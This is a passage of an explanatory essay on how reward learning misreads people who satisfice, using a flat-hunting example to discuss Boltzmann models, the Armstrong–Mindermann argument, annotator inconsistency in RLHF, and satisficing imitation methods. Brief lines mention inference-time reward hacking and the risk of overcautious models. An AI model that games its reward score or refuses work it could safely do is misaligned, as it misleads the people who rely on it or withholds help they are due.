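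As with a random utility model, the predictions can be accurate despite the mistake. Suppose the agent picks the next flat to show by a lottery in which a has six tickets, d three and c one. If the landlord withdraws a, she will take d three times as often as c, exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts. The model's predictions are also correct for every other menu, as long as the learner gives b a score so low that the model predicts she will never take it over another flat.

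Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when the Boltzmann model gives the right answer even though people don't follow it exactly. Leaving aside actions that a person never takes, the model is sure to identify the best action only if the person takes it more often than any other, but the woman takes her favourite flat least often of the three she accepts. They show that the model is sure to get the whole ranking right only if the learner's value of β is the only thing wrong with it. Since changing β doesn't change the ranking, adjusting it can't correct the mistake. If the learner sets β at 0.5 instead of 1, the gap between a and c doubles, but a stays on top.

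The second misreading occurs when her aspiration level changes at random. In the earlier example, she sees *a* before *c*, takes *a* 70% of the time, takes *c* 20% of the time, and leaves with nothing 10% of the time. The learner scores *a* above *c* by ln 3.5, about 1.25, although she takes *c* only when *a* isn't good enough.

This time the model does make bad predictions. If "no flat" counts as a third option, the model predicts that she will accept flat a 87.5% of the time when the agent offers only that flat, and flat c 67% of the time. She actually accepts flat a 70% of the time and flat c 90%. A researcher who checked would notice that something was wrong, but a learner that simply fits the formula to all the data would not correct itself. Given equal numbers of choices from the pair and from each flat alone, the best-fitting scores still put flat a above flat c by about 0.5.

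More data of the same kind narrow the learner's confidence interval around the wrong value. In the first example, the true gap between a and c is −3. After 100 choices, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.1 to 2.5, and after 10,000 choices it runs from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The error can also grow when a machine acts on it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models RLHF training as multiplying each output's original probability by exp(r/λ) and then rescaling, where r is the learned reward and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. If the learned reward partly reflects something irrelevant, training can make the outputs less acceptable to people, even though the reward seemed to predict their choices well.

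Suppose a program uses this formula, with λ at 1, to decide which satisfactory flat the woman sees first. Flat a's chance of being first rises from 60% to 78%, and flat c's falls from 10% to 2%. She still takes the first satisfactory flat she sees, so her choices appear to confirm the scores. If the learner then fits the model to these new choices, the gap between the scores of a and c doubles from 1.8 to 3.6.

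### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from methods

These mistakes come from a wrong assumption about how the woman chooses, so it might seem better for the learner to work out both what she likes and how she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it can't do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's habits and biases. If π is what the person would do in every possible situation, then p(R) = π. Their argument has six steps:

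1. The most a learner can discover by watching someone is π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows π completely, so further observation wouldn't help.
2. For any reward function, some planner turns it into π. One such planner ignores the reward function and produces π regardless. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
3. Some of the pairs that fit are absurd but easy to describe. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave like this. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the larger reward. In a third, she is penalised for whatever she does and always seeks the penalty.
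4. No pair that fits can be much simpler than these. Any such pair lets a computer work out π by applying p to R, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the absurd pairs.
5. If a pair fits, so does its reverse, in which the person has the opposite reward function and tries to do as badly as possible by it. Reversing both parts adds almost nothing to the description.
6. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision.

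Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor) won't lead a learner to the right reward function and will probably lead it to an absurd one.

If the agent always shows the flats alphabetically, all these explanations fit every choice the woman makes:

| How she chooses | Flat she likes best |
|---|---|
| Takes the first flat that is good enough | c |
| Takes the best flat | a |
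| Follows a fixed list (a, c, d, b) and doesn't care | none |
| Takes the flat she likes least | b |
| Takes the first flat that is bad enough | b |

The second step is a simple proof. The fourth and fifth steps depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, because someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express the few operations they need in short programs.

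The sixth step is only a conjecture. Their evidence for it includes research in which cultures and individuals disagreed about what is rational, and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple formula for rationality. But even without this step, the fifth shows that the learner can't use simplicity to determine whether the woman loves flat c or hates it.

On this argument, asking her doesn't help either, because what she says is also behaviour and so is part of π. The learner would have to assume that she says she likes c because she does like it.

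### If the learner can choose the aspiration level

The planners in this argument can be perverse. One might reasonably restrict the learner to ordinary satisficing, which rules out the possibility that the woman seeks out flats she dislikes. But if the learner can assign her any aspiration level, it still has too much freedom, because any record of choices fits someone with low enough standards. Favoring simpler explanations makes this worse, because "She takes whatever she sees first" is shorter than a description that gives an aspiration level and a value for each flat, and it leaves her tastes completely open.

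Suppose the learner also assumes full support, treats the search order as unrelated to her tastes, and starts with all 24 rankings equally likely. After many choices like those in the first misreading, only the six rankings that put b last remain. They are still equally likely, so the learner gives c a one-in-three chance of being best.

This is much better than being almost certain that a is the best, since the learner at least has a reason to show her c or ask about it. But how it ranks a, c and d depends entirely on its prior assumptions. If those had strongly favored a, the learner would still strongly favor a.

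### Adding assumptions or other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. The argument applies to people too, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set to build into machines. For example, assuming that people don't try to get what they dislike would remove the last two rows of the table. To remove the second row, the learner would need an assumption about whether she looks at everything.

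A learner could also try to discover a person's biases from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use an example to explain why assuming a particular bias is risky. A student allows a month for a paper they expect to take two weeks, but misses the deadline after several late nights because they underestimated the work. A learner that assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

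Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the rewards in some tasks. They tested both versions on simulated demonstrators who moved around a grid and had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact method, and this hurt performance more than learning the bias helped.

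Neither version would work well for the woman, even with a perfect network. If the agent always shows the flats alphabetically, the version that assumes she is close to optimal would push the learner towards the false ranking a, c, d, b. The version that uses known rewards is more promising. If she chooses among flats that differ only in rent, the learner can assume that she prefers the cheaper ones and might discover that she takes the first one she can afford. To apply this finding to her other choices, it must assume that she also satisfices when flats differ in other ways, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Even a learner that knows exactly how she chooses can't rank the satisfactory flats.

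The learner could discover that ranking by showing her a and c side by side and asking which she prefers, but it also has to interpret her earlier choices correctly. Suppose it has 100 ordinary choices (60 of a, 30 of d and 10 of c), then asks her to compare a and c ten times, and she picks c every time. If the learner fits the Boltzmann model to all 110 choices, it has 60 choices of a and 20 of c, so it still scores a higher, by ln 3. She would have to pick c more than 50 times in direct comparisons for c to score higher.

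The formula treats a choice of a as evidence against c even when she never saw c. The learner is wrong about her choice set, the options she was actually choosing from. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Freedman and colleagues studied this kind of error in 2020 and found that it can be catastrophic.

### How much a slightly wrong model matters

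No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives reasons for both pessimism and optimism about this.

The pessimistic result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model the learner assumes and any finite set of actions it observes, there is a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. Hong and colleagues construct this demonstrator by changing the probabilities of only the actions that happen to be in the data. They think a model is unlikely to be wrong about only those actions in practice.

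The optimistic result is that, under certain assumptions,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model,

where c is a positive constant (not the flat) and the error in the model is the average divergence between predicted and actual behaviour. Improving the model then steadily lowers the limit on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with short-sighted and overconfident demonstrators. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model more like the real players, it located the landing pad more accurately.

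The guarantee doesn't cover the woman. It requires the logarithm of each choice probability to curve downwards by at least a minimum amount as the rewards change. For a satisficer with a fixed level, that logarithm is flat wherever a change in value leaves the same options satisfactory. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the demonstrator's behaviour best, but many fit hers equally well. The model's error isn't small in her case either, because the Boltzmann model predicts that she takes c 93% of the time, and in the first misreading she takes it only 10% of the time.

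Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward functions by their parameters, which can be close even when the functions rank courses of action in opposite ways. Using a measure that is zero only when two reward functions give the same ranking, they prove that in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small error in predicted behaviour can accompany a large error in the inferred reward. They also prove that, under the usual models, the inferred reward can be badly wrong if the learner is even slightly mistaken about how much the person discounts the future or what the person's actions lead to.

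Someone who slightly prefers a to c behaves almost identically to someone who slightly prefers c to a, so a tiny error is enough to make a machine mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate's measure counts this as a complete reversal because it ignores the overall size of the rewards, but neither person would lose much from the mistake. The woman's case is worse in practice, because she loses a third of the value of her best flat. Skalse and Abate also describe what a learner can guarantee, not what usually happens, and they note that knowing more about the possible reward functions might avoid some of the problems.

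A simulation study, *Human irrationality* (2021), compared the harm from people's biases with the harm from ignoring them. Learners that wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice did much worse than learners with a correct model of the person's bias, and this difference was far larger than the differences between biases. In one example, a short-sighted person on a grid goes to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to see. A Boltzmann learner infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. It would make the same mistake about the woman, who takes a without having seen c.

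Many researchers have kept the Boltzmann formula and let β vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes methods that adjust β for each annotator or for the difficulty of the comparison, and proposes adjusting it for each response. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks for extra demonstrations of features the person seems to have overlooked, and gives the original demonstrations a low β for those features. A learner that did something similar with the woman's ordinary choices would be less likely to infer that she dislikes c. But if it set β close to zero for all of them, it would also ignore the useful evidence that she never takes b when she can find something better.

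Machines also have difficulty learning values from people whose standards change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on learning from imperfect demonstrators assumed that their way of behaving stayed fixed. It studies people whose behaviour changes because they are still learning. A satisficer who is more demanding on Monday than on Friday also violates this assumption, although she hasn't learned anything.

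### People who compare AI answers

Annotators, the people who compare AI answers for RLHF, see both options at once, so they are unlikely to miss one, as happened with flat c. But they can still satisfice over reasons. An annotator might think of one respectable reason to prefer an answer, choose that answer, and move on to the next pair.

Suppose one answer is well organised but gets an important date wrong, and the other is plainer but correct. Annotators who start with the layout choose the first answer and stop, while those who start by checking facts choose the second. If 80% start with the layout, the reward model scores the wrong answer higher by ln 4, about 1.4, even if every annotator would prefer the correct one after checking both layout and facts. The order in which annotators consider reasons has the same effect as the order in which the woman views flats.

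Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies a related model in which annotators pay limited attention. The logarithm of the odds that they choose one answer over another is

η + βΔ,

where Δ is how much better they would judge the first answer to be after full consideration, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the more familiar format. People may split evenly because the answers are equally good or because the difference is hard to see. Ordinary reward models treat both cases as a tie. This isn't satisficing, since attention here weakens the effect of quality without any point at which an answer becomes good enough. But it leads to a similar problem, and Xing proves that choices alone can't separate quality, attention and defaults.

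A reward model can get the ranking wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example based on Xing's, three answers X, Y and Z are in descending order of quality, and 100 people compare each pair. X beats Y and Z by 60 to 40 each, because its advantages are hard to see. Y beats Z by 88 to 12, because the difference is obvious. X has 120 wins and Y has 128. When every pair gets the same number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by total wins, so it puts Y first.

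More labels wouldn't change this. Even when annotators have no defaults and the learner knows how attentive they are, halving their attention roughly quadruples the minimum number of labels the learner needs to tell which of two similar answers is better.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from different language models. If a single score per model explained the votes, the models' advantages over one another would add up consistently around any cycle of models. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs, inconsistent cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant, but a single score still predicts the votes almost as well as possible. The cycles could also come from pooling votes across different people and questions, and the result is weaker when ties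 count as half a win for each side.

Response times could help show how close a comparison was. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, while the response time contained some. But this was a test of eyesight with a right answer. Someone who settles for the first reason they think of may also answer a difficult comparison quickly.

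*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about annotators from two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rated AI answers or the harmfulness of requests on a 100-point scale. When the same person rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and a reworded version at 0.

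These inconsistencies don't simply cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

It is unclear how much of this is satisficing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend changing the order of the answers to detect it, but their main experiments tested repeated and reworded items. They classified 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical items in PRISM as cases where the annotator had no real preference. They reply to the objection that annotators are just inattentive by saying that even people who pass attention checks are inconsistent. This doesn't rule out satisficing, because someone can read carefully enough to pass a check and still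 settle for the first judgement they can defend.

Other recent work suggests the problem could be widespread. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that noise in preference labels often exceeds 20% in real datasets, and that poor work is hard to detect because there is usually no correct answer to compare it with. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether annotators' judgements shift with their state while they work, and whether the effects persist in the trained model. A tired annotator whose standards fall during the day would be one example.

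### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy people's preferences. They cite Simon's work on satisficing as evidence that people aren't maximisers who make occasional random mistakes, and call for models that account for people's limited time and mental resources. They also doubt that better models would be enough, because they think people often construct preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose, and may have no settled way to weigh one value against another. A reward function that ranks every option might therefore describe preferences that the person doesn't have.

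In the examples, each flat has a definite value to the woman. But if she has never weighed c's extra space against a's shorter journey to work, she may have no preference between them. In that case, a learner that can't rank the two flats might not be missing anything.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit reward learning to narrow tasks where people are willing to put different values on a single scale. For other tasks, they propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on these standards. A letting assistant might have to show clients a varied selection of suitable flats before they sign, and avoid treating an early acceptance as proof that a client would dislike the rest. It could do both without knowing whether the woman prefers a or c.

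The proposal reduces how much a machine has to infer but does not eliminate the need for inference. To choose which flats to show the woman, the assistant needs some idea of what she would accept, which it may have to learn from her choices. It also has to decide how many to show her, which depends on how much she minds viewing them and how much she might gain. The people who agree on the standards can settle some of these questions in advance, but they would also have to judge what is good for someone who stops at the first acceptable flat.

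## Learning methods that do not assume the best option was chosen

The Boltzmann choice model gives wrong estimates of satisficers' preferences because it assumes that people choose their favourites most often. Several newer methods drop this assumption. Some are still designed to infer what people want, while others are designed only to find something people would accept, which takes much less information.

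### Aiming for what the demonstrator would accept

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of someone doing it. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from Simon's idea that people do hard tasks well enough, not as well as possible. (This is a different Shah from the one whose group tried to learn people's biases.) A novice at Lunar Lander may accept any landing that isn't a crash, even a slow and jerky one. The method trains the machine to land in a way the novice would also accept, without learning the novice's standards.

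Shah and colleagues work with costs instead of values, so lower is better. They call the record of one attempt a trajectory. A trajectory ξ is acceptable by a given standard if

cost_w(ξ) < ν,

where w is the weight the person gives to each kind of cost and ν is the limit on what they will tolerate. This limit is an aspiration level turned upside down. A person can have several standards at once, and some may apply only to part of the attempt, such as the final descent. An acceptable trajectory has to meet them all.

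A person's standards can also change between attempts as they gain experience or get tired. The method allows for this because it assumes only that each demonstration met the demonstrator's standards at the time.

Older methods don't guarantee an acceptable result. Feature matching, for example, trains the machine to match the demonstrators' average on each measured feature. If all the demonstrators weigh the features in the same way, the machine then does as well on average as they do, judged by that weighting, but an average result can still be unacceptable to everyone.

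Suppose two people play Lunar Lander, and we keep separate totals of how far the craft strays from the landing pad and how much it rotates during each attempt. The first player cares only about keeping distance below 5, and scores 4 for distance and 6 for rotation. The second cares only about keeping rotation below 3, and scores 8 for distance and 2 for rotation. Both are happy with their own landings, but a machine that matches their averages would score 6 for distance and 4 for rotation, which neither player would accept.

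### Doing at least as well on every feature

Shah and colleagues instead train the machine to reduce its subdominance, which measures how far it is from beating a demonstration on every feature:

subdominance = Σ max(0, α_k (f_k(ξ) − f_k(ξ̃)) + 1).

The sum runs over the features k, where f_k(ξ) is the machine's cost on feature k, f_k(ξ̃) is the demonstration's cost, and α_k is a positive number that sets a margin. A feature adds to the sum unless the machine's cost on it is at least 1/α_k lower than the demonstration's. When there are several demonstrations, the learner averages over them.

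The table shows three possible landings by the machine, with both margins set at 1.

| Machine's landing | Distance | Rotation | Subdominance, first player (4, 6) | Subdominance, second player (8, 2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the averages | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| More precise | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| More precise and smoother | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both players would accept the last landing, and the proof doesn't depend on what they care about:

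1. If the subdominance is zero, the machine's cost is no higher than the demonstration's on any feature.
2. A weighted sum of the machine's costs is then no higher than the same sum for the demonstration, as long as no weight is negative.
3. The demonstration met the person's standard, so its weighted cost was below ν. The machine's cost must be below ν too.

This works for any non-negative weights and any limit the demonstration met, so the learner doesn't need to know the weights or the limit. The proof covers standards for whole attempts. For standards that apply to part of an attempt, Shah and colleagues compare short stretches of the machine's trajectory with stretches of the demonstration.

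In training, a demonstration stops influencing the machine on any feature where the machine already beats it by the margin. For the second landing in the table, only the second player's rotation still influences the machine. The machine therefore learns from the best demonstrations on each feature without anyone labeling them.

The number of demonstrations that still have an influence also gives an estimate of how well the machine will do on new ones. If 15 out of 100 still have an influence, the machine should satisfy about 85% of new demonstrations on average. This assumes that the demonstrations are independent draws from the same source, and that if the machine can achieve two combinations of costs, it can achieve any combination in between.

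### How well it worked

Shah and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each from a deliberately mediocre program. They measured how often the machine did at least as well as a demonstration on every feature, and divided this by how often one randomly chosen demonstration met the same standard against another. A score of 1 means that the machine met the standard no more often than a random demonstration did.

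The main version of their method scored between 1.03 and 2.64 on the five tasks. It scored lowest on Lunar Lander, but no older method scored above 0.02 there. A version that compared stretches of trajectories reached 1.49.

On each of the three robot-walking tasks, however, an older method scored highest. Copying the demonstrator's actions scored 8.73 on one of them, and a method that trains the machine to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator scored 6.40 on another. Both methods scored zero on Lunar Lander, so the new method's advantage is that it works more consistently.

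A machine can also do a task very well and still fail this test. T-REX, a method that learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations, kept a pole balanced on a moving cart almost perfectly, but it moved the cart from side to side much more than the demonstrators had and scored only 0.04 for acceptability.

The new method also did well by the games' own scoring. On Lunar Lander it averaged 268 points, compared with 113 for demonstrations it hadn't trained on and 256 for the best older method. Shah and colleagues then collected landings by non-experts using game controllers. The players averaged 173 points and the main version of the new method averaged 193, while the older methods all averaged below zero. Three of the new method's other four versions also averaged below zero, and the fourth averaged 6.

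### What the guarantee depends on

The designer has to choose the right features and know whether higher or lower values of each are better. Shah and colleagues give an example in which every step adds a penalty of 10 until the machine completes the task. A demonstrator who succeeds in four steps has a total penalty of 40. A machine that succeeds in six steps has a penalty of 60, but one that fails after three has a penalty of only 30, so its failure counts as better than the demonstrator's success. Where this was a problem, they added a penalty for ending an attempt early.

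They also had the machine learn its own features by comparing acceptable and unacceptable demonstrations. On Lunar Lander, this version had the highest acceptability score of all, 2.24, and did at least as well as many demonstrations on every measured feature. But it averaged −269 points in the game, worse than the program's worst demonstration, which scored −196. The machine may have kept its penalties low by ending attempts early.

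The guarantee also fails if the demonstrator wasn't satisfied with the demonstration. One of the human landings scored −419, which probably didn't satisfy the player, so a landing that scores slightly better isn't necessarily acceptable. The same problem arises when a satisficer finds no acceptable option and takes the best one available.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the learner doesn't infer how people trade one feature against another. For example, flat a has 40 square metres and is 10 minutes from work, while flat c has 70 and is 30 minutes away. If the woman takes a, the learner can guarantee only that she would accept flats at least as large and at least as close. None of the other flats meets both conditions, so the learner can't recommend c, although she would prefer it. If another client had taken flat b, which has 60 square metres and is 45 minutes away, the learner could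 safely offer that client c, which is larger and closer.

The method is most useful when the machine can improve on every aspect of a demonstration at once, as when a computer lands a spacecraft more precisely and more smoothly than a novice. *Value-Aligned Imitation via focused Satisficing*, an earlier abstract of the same work, points out that a machine much more capable than its demonstrators can satisfy people with different aims. The method is less useful when the options are fixed. A letting agent, for example, can't make flat c closer to work.

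### Goals under which nobody falls too far short

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, try to recover what people want. Their method assumes a known upper limit on how far each demonstrator's results could fall short of the best possible. For a satisficer who can always find a satisfactory option, the gap between the best option and the aspiration level is one such limit. The method therefore doesn't require the exact aspiration level, but it does require knowing roughly how far below the best option that level might be.

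The learner then keeps every reward function r that satisfies

(highest reward anyone could get under r) − (reward demonstrator k gets under r) ≤ ε_k

for every demonstrator k, where ε_k is that person's limit. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to a fixed total, because otherwise doubling all the rewards would double everyone's shortfall. As with the population methods that only narrow down the possible aspiration levels, the learner ends up with a set of possibilities.

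Suppose we rescale the flats' values to add up to 100, so that a is worth 26 points, b 13, c 39 and d 22. A client with these tastes always takes a, which is worth 13 points less than c, the best flat. If the learner sets the limit at 15, it keeps every set of scores in which no flat beats a by more than 15 points. These include the true scores, but also 20 for a, 35 for b, 25 for c and 20 for d, which would make b the best.

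A second client with the same tastes sees c first and always takes it, with a limit of 5. The learner can then discard the scores that make b the best, because b would beat c by 10, which is more than the limit. Each new demonstrator adds another condition, so the set of possible reward functions can shrink but never grow. Kim and colleagues show that it shrinks exactly when some reward function still in the set would make the new demonstrator fall short by more than their limit. A third client who takes a with a limit of 15 would therefore not shrink the set.

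The learner can never rule out that all four flats are equally good, however many people it observes, because in that case nobody falls short. At least one reward function therefore always fits, so the learner can't detect that a limit is too strict by finding that none do. If it had given the first client a limit of 10, it would have discarded the true scores and still had many others that fit.

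People often won't know the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest treating the limits as settings to tune, starting loose and tightening gradually while checking how well the learner performs. They acknowledge that they don't have a more principled way to set them, and that this remains an open problem.

The learner also has to pick one reward function from the set before it can act. Kim and colleagues choose the one that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline known to be much worse. With a satisficer, this can repeat the Boltzmann model's mistake. Suppose the only demonstrator is the woman, who takes a 60% of the time, d 30% and c 10%. She gets 26 points on average, so a limit of 15 keeps her true scores in the set. If the baseline is someone who always takes b, the rule gives about 64 points to a, 36 to d and none to b. It also gives none to c, her favourite, because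 she rarely sees it first.

More varied demonstrators would help, and Kim and colleagues prove two results about when they help enough. The first requires that some mixture of the demonstrators behave almost optimally and that the limits on their shortfalls be small. The second applies even if no one is close to optimal, but each badly wrong reward function must be ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit. This requires some of the limits to be close to people's actual shortfalls.

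They tested the second case on a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured the error in the learned rewards by how far the truly best behaviour would fall short under them. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method based on the Boltzmann formula, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

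In another experiment, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. After training on all five, a small language model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. With the standard method, it did so only 32% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

These demonstrators were ignorant of different things, so each taught the learner something new. Flat-hunters who all read the same list from the top would mostly choose the same flats, so adding more of them would help the learner much less.

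### Inferring how far a person searched

A learner could also try to work out how much searching lies behind each choice. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that a person follows a known search procedure and stops after a certain number of steps, which they call a budget. The learner estimates the person's goal and budgets together, using

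P(action) = Σ p(β) × P(action, given the goal and budget β),

where the sum runs over possible budgets β and p(β) is the probability of each. The calculation is manageable for procedures that can stop at any point, because running the longest search produces the results of all the shorter ones along the way.

They illustrate this with someone walking through a maze towards one of two stars. The walker goes to the orange star when both are easy to reach, but settles for the blue one when the route to the orange star is hard to find. In the Boltzmann model, the choice depends only on how good each option is, so it can't explain the change. The woman behaves similarly. She would take c if she saw it next to a, but she takes a when c is two viewings further down the list. A learner that allowed for a short search wouldn't have to conclude that she dislikes c.

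However, a budget differs from an aspiration level. Someone with a budget of two viewings looks at two flats whatever they are like and takes the better one, while the woman stops at the first flat that is good enough. If the order is b, a, c, d, she rejects b and takes a, which looks like a budget of two. If the order is then a, c, b, d, she takes a without seeing c. A learning method that still assumed a budget of two would wrongly infer that she had compared a with c and preferred a.

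Jacob and colleagues first tested their method on simulated walkers who looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. It predicted the walkers' next moves correctly 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also inferred how many steps ahead the walkers looked almost perfectly, and they think its wrong predictions came entirely from misjudging how much the walkers valued each exit. Conditions were ideal because the method was given the exact kind of search the walkers used, but it was still easier to infer how far they searched than what they wanted.

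With real people, the gains in prediction were small. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, the method predicted the intended colour about as well as simpler models did. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with about 43.8% for the best alternative. The inferred budgets made sense, since they were larger for stronger players and for games with more time per move.

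The chess results show that a learner can estimate how much people search when it already knows their goal. All the players wanted to win, and the researchers used about six million moves to train a model to evaluate positions before they estimated any search budgets. Nobody can do the same for the woman, because her values are what the learner is trying to discover. The method also depends on knowing the search procedure, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't get that kind of assumption from behaviour alone.

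### Setting minimum standards for a language model

In the methods so far, any aspiration level belongs to the person whose behaviour the machine observes. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method called SITAlign, in which developers set the levels themselves. They choose one main objective, such as helpfulness, and minimum levels for others, such as harmlessness. The language model then tries to maximise

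expected helpfulness − β × (distance from the original model's behaviour),

subject to

expected harmlessness ≥ t,

where t is the minimum level and β controls how far the model may depart from its usual behaviour. This happens while the model writes its answer, so it needs no retraining. At each step the method takes ten candidates for the next word or part of a word, and estimates how helpful and harmless the finished answer would be with each. It then makes the better candidates more likely. It gives weight to harmlessness only if the answer would otherwise fall below the minimum.

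To choose the minimum, the researchers generated 20 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to score them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so −12 seemed a reasonable minimum. No user's choices went into setting it, and a user with stricter standards might not be satisfied.

In tests judged by GPT-4, SITAlign raised the win-or-tie rate for helpfulness by 22.3% over a leading method that maximises a weighted mix of helpfulness and harmlessness. The other method did better on harmlessness, but SITAlign still met the minimum for harmlessness that the researchers had set. When they raised that minimum, answers became less helpful and, beyond a certain point, hardly any more harmless.

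The minimum applies to the expected score, so a language model could give some answers below it if others were far enough above it. The woman, by contrast, never takes b when she can find something better. SITAlign also still maximises helpfulness, as measured by an imperfect reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why this can backfire. The more answers a system generates before picking the one with the highest score, the more likely it is to pick one whose score is much too high for its quality. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* does not establish whether minimum levels reduce this problem.

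Setting a minimum score at least removes the pressure to keep raising the score once it is good enough. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) sets a minimum safety score for models that reason before they answer, because maximising the score could make them overcautious and worse at reasoning. The paper acknowledges that its results depend on how well the reward model judges safety.

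### Machines that satisfice

Building a machine that satisfices differs from learning from a person who does, because the user can tell the machine what is good enough. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. Their agent plans its actions so that the expected results fall within the requested range, if possible. It doesn't look for the cheapest fruit, and it can use the remaining freedom to choose actions with fewer side effects. They designed it this way because an agent that maximises a badly specified goal may do something extreme. The agent doesn't have to infer a hidden aspiration level, but the user has to know what to ask for. If the agent had to infer this from the user's past choices,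 it would face the same difficulties as any other observer. Asking for too much can also cause trouble. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that a related kind of agent never settles on an action if its aspiration level is out of reach.
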